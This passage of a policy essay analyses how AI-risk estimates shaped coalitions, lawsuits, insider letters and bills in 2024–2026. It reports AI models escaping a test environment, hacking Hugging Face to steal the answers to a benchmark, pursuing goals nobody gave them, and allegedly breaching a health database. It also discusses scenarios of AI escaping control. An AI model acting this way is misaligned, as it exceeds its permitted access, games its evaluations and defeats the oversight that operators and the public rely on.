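| 2 | Same | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Same | Capability (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Same | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Same | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

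The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment allows for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, since some would look true by luck. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

Only one of the seven changes is negative. It narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In the one change that clearly meets the standard, people who had read about existential threats thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm. The headlines did raise readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. In the third experiment, people still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

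This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers indifferent to bias or job losses. But readers could rate every danger highly, whereas institutions have to choose which ones to address. If a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI and gives three to extinction, it has seven left for everything else, even if its members care as much about discrimination as before. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

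*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise, political agendas and regulators' attention. Finding out would require records of grants and hearings, and an estimate of where the money and time would otherwise have gone. A donor who stopped paying for research on extinction might switch to pandemics and give nothing to AI ethics.

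### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people at a Marriott in New Orleans, most of them from outside the AI world. The meeting ran from 26 to 28 January, according to its agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (2026). *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives, and progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president met supporters of Donald Trump. Max Tegmark had invited people personally, after a trial meeting in Manhattan.

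The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, called this "a very deliberate design choice". She had noticed that companies' views came to dominate other events because of their size and money. The institute had invited people from the industry to its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis were among those who endorsed the 23 principles it produced. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, told Nguyen that former colleagues now ran corporations racing one another to AGI.

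Every position in the New Orleans text won approval from at least 94% of the people there. Such high agreement in a mixed group is less surprising given that the organisers had chosen the guests and people at earlier workshops had already worked on the wording.

The institute published the result on 4 March. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five themes.

| Theme | Number of principles | Example |
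|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Operators can promptly shut down powerful AI systems |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Clear labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Developers are liable for defects |

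By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. They include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Yoshua Bengio, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. PauseAI and ControlAI also signed, so supporters of a ban on superintelligence found many partners outside the safety community while still arguing with colleagues within it. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft signed too, despite the closed door in New Orleans.

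Some endorsements came with conditions. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the largest US union federation, said it supported "the spirit" of the principles and added eight policies of its own, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. It wants humans to stay in charge because it considers AI less capable than its sellers claim, and it argued that AI doesn't replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require. Another signer, Roman Yampolskiy, wants humans in charge for nearly the opposite reason. He puts p(doom) at 99.9% because he expects AI to surpass everyone and escape control.

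### Which principles depend on p(doom)

Most of the 33 principles would make sense to someone whose p(doom) is zero. The table compares six of them.

| Principle | Reasons unrelated to extinction | How much p(doom) matters |
|---|---|---|
| No exploiting children's emotional attachment | Chatbots can already harm children | Hardly at all |
| Labels on AI content | Fraud and misinformation | Hardly at all |
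| No AI monopolies | Prices, wages and political influence | A little |
| An off switch for powerful systems | Faulty systems can do damage today | A little, because the precaution is cheap |
| No AI designed to replicate or improve itself autonomously | Cybersecurity | A lot, because the rule would stop research that companies value |
| No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Jobs, or a moral objection to replacing humans | A lot, because people would give up large benefits |

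By a rough count, only three principles would be hard to justify to someone who thought a catastrophe practically impossible: the last two in the table and a requirement for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control. A group could support even these without a high p(doom). A union might support the prohibition because it expects superintelligence to take its members' jobs, and a church might think that building a replacement for humanity is wrong however safe it is.

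The superintelligence principle has almost the same conditions as the institute's October 2025 statement. A parents' group that signs the declaration because it wants to protect children from chatbots therefore also endorses a ban that it might never have supported separately. This makes support for the ban look much broader, but nobody knows how many of the signers would campaign for it.

The institute also polled 1,004 likely US voters in February. *New Poll* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that 69% agreed with the prohibition and 9% disagreed. No single principle in the published results had less support, and the most popular, human authority to override AI, got 85%. The pollsters also asked people to choose between a vision of human control, protection for children, privacy and accountable companies, and one of fast progress with few rules. People preferred the first by 80% to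 10%, with support from 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's. These questions measure which ideas appeal to people, but not what they would give up to get them. For example, a voter can like both a ban on superintelligence and the medical discoveries that it might delay.

### Believing a warning from people you distrust

In September 2026, after Amodei and other company leaders called for slower development, groups that had long campaigned against those companies had to decide how to respond. One was Fight for the Future, a digital rights organisation known for opposing AI in surveillance and warfare. It titled its statement *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

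Evan Greer, the group's director, said that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires" but that people should believe them about the danger. She wanted strict regulation to hold companies accountable for harm already done and to prevent future harm. Greer called unregulated AI "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself". She gave no probability, and "if not humanity itself" is a weak claim about extinction.

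Whether it makes sense to believe a warning from someone you consider dishonest depends on what the speaker gains by it. A company's warning about extinction is poor evidence if it mainly helps the company attract investors, as some critics argued in 2023, but the company would have little reason to invent it if it mainly invites lawsuits and strict laws. Company leaders probably have both incentives, so their warnings are more convincing when other evidence supports them. Some such evidence existed by September, because OpenAI's models had hacked into another AI company on their own in July.

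Bristow and colleagues recommend that people act as "surprising validators" by openly saying when they agree with the other side. Greer did this in her statement without adopting the safety community's programme. She asked for rules that neither undermine open-source models nor entrench the largest companies. To win her support, safety advocates who want licences for frontier models would have to show that small developers could get one. Those who want to restrict public downloads of powerful models could expect her to oppose them.

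### A lawsuit that uses the companies' own warnings

Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, usually calls for product liability, labels on AI content, and civil rights protection against biased algorithms. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and dozens of other companies published a letter warning of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Public Citizen replied with a statement headed *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, which accused the companies of fighting the safeguards that would help.

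On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs allege that the companies broke it by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and developing AGI or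 superintelligence.

The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with past incidents. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July and hacked an outside platform, and that the company didn't find out for days. Other alleged incidents include an intrusion into an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs turn to the larger danger only after these incidents, citing the companies' own acknowledgements of it. Swenson gives the example of Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

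Campaigners who argue this way don't need a p(doom) of their own. They can say that a company should not be allowed to continue if it believes there is a 25% chance of disaster, and leave the company to defend either the estimate or its behaviour. If the tactic works, executives may become less willing to give estimates in public.

The suit also goes against the expectation that broad alliances have to make mild demands. Its plaintiffs include a consumer group and a child safety group, yet they asked for something close to an indefinite pause at five companies. Such a demand is easier to make in a lawsuit than in a bill, because four organisations can file a suit without a majority in Congress. Winning may be difficult. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe, and no court had ruled on the plaintiffs' claims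 when they filed.

Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as had Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which supplied one of the lawyers. The groups therefore at least knew they shared some aims, though this doesn't prove that the declaration led to the suit.

### What each side gains and gives up

These alliances give the safety community more influence over lawmakers. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union could have pushed for child safety on its own but would have put only limited pressure on lawmakers. She said they would be nervous if other unions, religious groups and allies from the opposing party joined in. The same logic applies to groups worried about extinction, which have far fewer members than a teachers' union.

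Joining a broad coalition may dilute a safety group's demands. Suppose a group campaigning alone has a 2% chance of winning a law that requires independent review of highly autonomous AI. A broad coalition has a 30% chance of winning some AI law, and a 10% chance that any law it wins would include that review, so joining raises the group's chance to 3%. If the 10% were 5%, the group's chance would fall to 1.5% and it would do better alone. Child protection and labelling are cheaper and more popular, so legislators may pass those measures and drop the rest.

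The ethics community and its allies gain mainly money and urgency from these alliances. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states under the slogan "Protect What's Human", according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). But these groups risk helping to make AI companies look more powerful than they are. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers would cooperate if the safety community admitted that talk of extinction benefits those companies, whether or not the risk is real.

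Partners can also want opposite things on related issues. The declaration calls for protecting children and for giving people power over their personal data. A law that makes chatbot users prove their age might help protect children but reduce people's power over their data. Florida legislators considered a bill requiring a parent's permission for a child to have a companion chatbot account, and its opponents included people who object to age verification and digital IDs. Humans First, a group that had signed the declaration, supported the bill. But Spitfire News reported that the group's organisers mentioned the bill only briefly at a March meeting for New Yorkers of all political views.

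That alliance was short-lived. The meeting's organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, known through the left-wing Sunrise Movement, and its speakers included Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show. During the meeting, Trump's adviser David Sacks attacked the group online as "a censorship power play" (NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*). A month later, Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with an "America First" AI policy. This narrower identity may help it with Republican politicians, but it gives progressives little reason to stay.

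The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, which reported the change, traced the group's origins to effective altruism. Any campaign started by people worried about extinction can expect similar coverage, which will do more damage if supporters didn't already know about those origins. The Pro-Human AI Declaration does not use the word "extinction", although the institute that wrote its preamble was founded to reduce extreme risks. The best-known signers would have known the institute's views, since Bannon, Rice and Bengio had all signed its call to prohibit superintelligence five months earlier. A parent who joins after seeing an advertisement about children and chatbots may know much less, and could feel used on learning what worries the organisers most.

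Stating the motive openly will put some partners off, but perhaps fewer than in 2023. A consumer group that usually demands labels and liability signed the November complaint, which describes AI as a product that "could kill us all".

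## AI company staff and executives as allies

The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit used executives' warnings as evidence against their companies. Other campaigners would rather have those executives, or at least their staff, as allies. Company insiders work with models the public hasn't seen, and opponents can't easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. But many of them own shares in the companies they warn about, so outsiders have to ask whether a warning, or a proposed law, serves the public or the company.

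Insiders' knowledge also has limits. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and alerted law enforcement before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

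### Why people who fear AI build it

Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, yet he runs one of the companies building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices could make the danger very small. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

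Since many companies can build powerful AI, Amodei thinks a careful one reduces the total risk by taking part. He calls this a "race to the top", in which the careful company publishes safety methods that others can copy and attracts staff who value them. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

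This argument depends on both Amodei's public estimate of a 25% chance of disaster and what he thinks the chance would have been if Anthropic had never existed. The 25% alone doesn't show whether he should keep building. If he thinks the chance without Anthropic would have been 30%, the company lowers the risk by five percentage points, and he has a good reason to continue. If he thinks it would have been 20%, the company raises the risk by five points, and he should close it.

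Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can also influence others from second place. Any company can also argue that it should lead because it is the most careful. If five chief executives each believe their company is the most careful, all five will race, even though at least four are mistaken.

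The dispute sharpened in November, after Scott Alexander published an essay against "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the advice that worried companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do and worried employees should resign and explain why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attacked Alexander's fallback plan, in which the most careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thought this amounted to the same thing as the openly nationalistic case for racing.

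In a reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander said the fallback was only his third choice. He would most like a mutual pause that included governments, and failing that, a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) also opposed SURA, although he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He argued that careful companies need a lead over the others to have time for delays and extra monitoring. Despite their differences, both think one company shouldn't stop alone.

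In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests an intermediate option in which one leading company would stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the research if nobody else stopped. If the attempt failed, the company would lose some of its lead but remain in the field, which answers much of Decker's objection. But, as Irving acknowledges, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was persuading anyone.

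### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of competing AI companies jointly published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They describe a "real risk" that AI which automates AI research will improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

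An early version of the open letter listed 1,171 signers, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI itself said the world may at some point need to slow AI down, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

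The letter gives no probability of catastrophe and doesn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but would like to have the option. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted more, writing beside his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Boaz Barak, who had found the 2025 call for a prohibition vague, signed this letter. Some employees hadn't signed in 2025 because they feared for their careers, but this time they could sign alongside their bosses.

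The request also suited people who wanted to slow down but didn't trust their competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might rather they all slowed down than none did, but each gains by continuing while the others wait, so they all continue. A government that could bind every company and check compliance would change this. After the Hugging Face attack, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

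The companies also had a more ordinary reason to want a government plan. According to Nolan, the Trump administration had restricted advanced models for two months with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. A company treated this way might welcome predictable rules even if its leaders thought extinction was impossible.

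### Five days in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *Real Threat or PR Stunt* (Stauffer, 2026) reports that he had worked there for six weeks after nearly three years at OpenAI. At both companies he researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Coxon accused both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible AI company, according to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026).

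Coxon also wrote that the people who build AI, including his colleagues, sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers choose more sensible-sounding words for the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected the responses from current and former staff.

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called Coxon correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.
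- Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the view was common among her peers.
- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying".
- Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction, and Paul Christiano warned of an irreversible loss of control in the near future. These replies support Coxon's claim that serious worry was common inside the companies. They don't show how common it was, because people who disagreed had less reason to reply. They give weaker support to his deadline of "the end of the decade", or 2030, because the decade Hubinger referred to runs to 2036.

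Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was published four days after the resignation and called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

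In January Amodei had kept his distance from campaigners for a pause. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism" and complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In September he still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

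Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably that summer, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had acted together towards a goal nobody had given them. He feared that a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Current models had also become an "almost endless gold mine" for safety researchers, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the policy threshold model, he had come to believe that a slowdown would remove a larger share of the risk. He could have reached that conclusion without raising his p(doom).

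### Two plans on the same day

The September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. It said pacing didn't mean halting model training. On 30 November Amodei outlined a law, and Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman published their own plan the same day.

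Amodei's law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and would make companies wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely.

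The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Nearest policy demand |
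|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Government support for tools that could slow AI development | Preparation for a slowdown |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside companies, then agreed limits on the pace of progress | Outside testing, then a slowdown |
| Amodei, November | A law with risk assessments, testing, waiting periods and a power to block training | Disclosure, outside testing and a slowdown, with some government control |
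| Altman and Brockman, November | Agreed limits on capability, which companies pass only with adequate safeguards | A slowdown that could become a prohibition |

OpenAI's plan is closer than Amodei's to the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants. If nobody could show adequate safeguards at some limit, companies would have to stop there, perhaps permanently. The institute's version also requires public support. But OpenAI's plan rests on an agreement among the companies, so its strength depends on who judges the safeguards and what happens to a company that ignores the limit.

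How to measure capabilities is another weak point. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He published Anthropic's own figures anyway and offered to work together. Both men had signed the July letter and agreed that the world needs tools for pacing AI, but they had not agreed on which to use.

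"Pacing" may be a conflationary term in Critch's sense. Amodei uses it to mean that companies keep improving their models, but more slowly. Someone who wants a full stop could also say that the frontier needs pacing. Berkowitz wondered whether even the four company leaders meant the same thing by "slow".

Some people who want more than a slowdown were unimpressed. Olle Häggström, who thinks companies should stop even if their competitors don't, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85 after reading what Anthropic would do voluntarily. For 14 days after training each leading model, the company would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström calculated that this would gain humanity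 84 days if AI needed six more generations to escape human control.

With the same six generations, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. But Häggström's calculation assumes that all progress stops during each wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If progress only slowed to its unassisted speed, a 14-day wait would gain about a week, or less if older models kept helping. Waiting periods would gain more time if AI came to do most of the research.

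Mowshowitz signed the call for a prohibition and thought Anthropic's standards were far too low, but he agreed with several of Amodei's positions on the law. A campaigner who wants a ban can therefore still work with Amodei on evaluators or liability.

### Who gains from the warnings

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, responded to the September essay by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". When Amodei published his outline of a law in November, along with voluntary measures, Sacks called it regulatory capture too, as Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports.

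Rules can protect the large companies that have to follow them. If every developer of a powerful model has to pay for the same tests, the expense matters much less to a company with billions in revenue than to a new competitor. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a related charge from the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open-weight models, which anyone can download. However, it has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business as well as public safety.

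Another accusation, also made in 2023, is that the warnings are advertising. Quartz said an earlier warning by Amodei read partly as a "positioning statement", and Zeteo asked whether the worried staff would give up their wealth when Anthropic's planned share sale raised billions. This explanation fits chief executives' essays better than it fits Coxon's message that his employer was acting irresponsibly.

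Executives may also support moderate rules to avoid harsher ones. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Bernie Sanders was already campaigning to ban the most advanced AI, and a waiting period of two or three months is a better outcome for an AI company than a ban.

The economist Bruce Yandle gave a general account of such alliances in 1983, using as his example American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws shut their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had the money to reward politicians who did.

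In disputes over AI, critics cast the safety community as the Baptists and the companies as the bootleggers. The comparison is useful because it draws attention to the details of a law. The bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, but would have lost their business if people had stopped drinking. Likewise, an AI company might support expensive tests for anyone who trains a large model but oppose a rule that makes it hold back its own best model. The comparison fits less well when it comes to motives, because a bootlegger doesn't have to believe that drinking is a sin, while a company leader can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also profit from the rules meant to prevent it.

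### Telling sincerity from interest

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, answered the charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing by saying he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Outsiders can't check whether he would, but they can learn more from actions that a worried person would take and a purely self-interested one would avoid.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive's warnings are sincere. A sincere executive would have a 60% chance of supporting a rule that would hurt the company, and an insincere one would have a 10% chance. If the executive supports the rule, the probability that the warnings are sincere rises to 86% (0.3 ÷ 0.35). If the rule would help the company instead, both kinds of executive might have a 90% chance of supporting it, and the observer would learn nothing about sincerity from that support.

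| Action or position | What it costs Anthropic | What Anthropic gains | Evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting stricter state laws stand | More rules to follow | Very little | Strong, if its lobbyists agree |
| Keeping companies fully liable for harm | Damages and legal fees | Very little | Strong, if its lobbyists agree |
| Delaying its next model by at least six weeks | Time against its rivals | Better security and good publicity | Moderate |
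| Admitting outside evaluators | Privacy, and perhaps embarrassment | Customers' trust | Moderate |
| Blocking chip sales to China | Very little | Weaker foreign competitors | Weak |
| A crackdown on distillation | Very little | Protection from copying | Weak |

Amodei has taken all six positions. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits. These positions are hard to explain as regulatory capture, because a company seeking protection would normally want one weak national rule and less liability. But a company can state a position in an essay without lobbying for it. Anthropic's leaked draft bill in October led one journalist to conclude that the company was putting its business first, so campaigners have reason to watch what its lobbyists ask for.

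The waiting period is also an odd choice for a company trying to keep its lead. It would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would bind the leading developer most and give the others a chance to catch up. Anthropic's voluntary 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 it wants the law to require. The Straits Times takes the difference as a sign of investor pressure. It could also be a sincere company's response to a prisoner's dilemma, since a long wait would hurt Anthropic badly if nobody else waited. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading publicly earlier that month, were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors don't seem to have expected the delays to cost much.

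For the same reason, Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. Sincere and insincere leaders would both hesitate to stop alone, so a refusal is weak evidence either way. A pause of the kind Irving describes would be stronger evidence, because the company would lose something even if its rivals didn't follow, and a leader who wanted only publicity could get it more easily in other ways.

Campaigners don't need to know why a company supports a particular rule before supporting it themselves. A bill that lets outside evaluators into every frontier company has the same effect whether its corporate supporters are afraid of AI or acting out of self-interest. Motive matters more when the bill is vague, or when campaigners let a company help write it, because they then depend on choices they can't see.

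### What the numbers changed

Few of the estimates that caused alarm in September were new to people in the field. Hubinger had earlier put existential risk at about 80%, Christiano had published his 46% estimate in 2023, and Amodei had given his one in four in 2025. Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than a thousand employees had asked for a way to slow AI down, in a letter that gave no probability estimate. Much of the alliance among insiders therefore existed before the September estimates.

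Public attention did change after Hubinger's post, which drew about 40 million views within days, and lawmakers pleaded with the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI. A plain figure from a named employee, who risked annoying his employer by giving it, may have reached people who had ignored years of surveys. It probably also made it easier for others to speak. Wang said the worry was common among her peers, which suggests that many had kept it within the companies, as Hendrycks said some industry leaders had done before the extinction statement.

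Other causes could have had the same effect, though, including the recent Hugging Face attack, voters' dislike of data centres, and the midterm elections, which were less than two months away. Amodei attributed his own change of mind to the speed of AI research and to the attack. Not everyone was alarmed by the warnings. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. By December, Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

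The September estimates also did little to bring together people who disagreed about what to do. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. But Coxon had just left Anthropic because he thought it was acting irresponsibly, while Hubinger still worked there and thought it was trying its best.

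## Which alliances formed around actual laws

Bills show more directly than people's choice of employer whether p(doom) estimates predict which side someone takes, because everyone responds to the same text. American legislators have argued over several frontier AI bills since 2024, and many of the people who decided the outcomes have never given a p(doom).

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report safety incidents within 72 hours and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The state's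 attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. On the list of policy demands, the bill falls between outside testing and approval before release, because developers would have decided for themselves whether to release a model but might have had to defend that decision in court.

The table sets the best-known supporters and opponents beside their public estimates.

| Person | Estimate | Position on SB 1047 | Other possible reasons |
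|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, after allowing for others' views | Supported | None obvious, as he had left Google |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | Supported | None obvious |
| Stuart Russell | No figure, but many warnings | Supported | None obvious |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | Supported, calling it a "tough call" | A feud with OpenAI, though the bill would also have covered his own company |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Asked for changes, then cautiously approved | The bill would have covered his company |
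| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No figure, but signed the extinction statement | His company opposed it | The bill would have covered his company |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | Below 0.01% | Opposed | Meta released open-weight models |
| Andrew Ng | No meaningful risk of extinction | Opposed | Invests in AI start-ups |
| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University | No figure | Opposed | Works in academia and runs a start-up |

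Among people who had given a p(doom) estimate, the estimate predicts fairly well whether they supported the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Musk all gave estimates of 10% or more and supported it, while LeCun's estimate was close to zero and he opposed it. Musk is the most informative case because his company would have had to obey the law. However, these are only a few famous people who chose to speak up.

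P(doom) explains companies' positions less well. SB 1047 demanded less than the licences OpenAI had advocated in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, yet the company opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. That may have been its sincere view, but a federal licence was hypothetical, whereas SB 1047 was about to go to the governor. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter in favour of the bill, so employers' positions didn't necessarily reflect what their staff believed.

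Despite Amodei's estimate, Anthropic at first asked Wiener to weaken the bill. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly for harm that had occurred, rather than tell them in advance how to prevent it. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions in August. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain.

Views on open models explain much of the remaining opposition. Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can modify the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Li argued that holding the developer responsible for what others did with the model would discourage open releases, which universities and small companies depend on. Ng compared the bill to blaming the maker of an electric motor because a customer put it in a bomb. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% could accept either argument, since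 the dispute is about who should answer for a harm, not how likely it is. Someone who expects a released model to help kill millions will be more willing to give up open releases, though.

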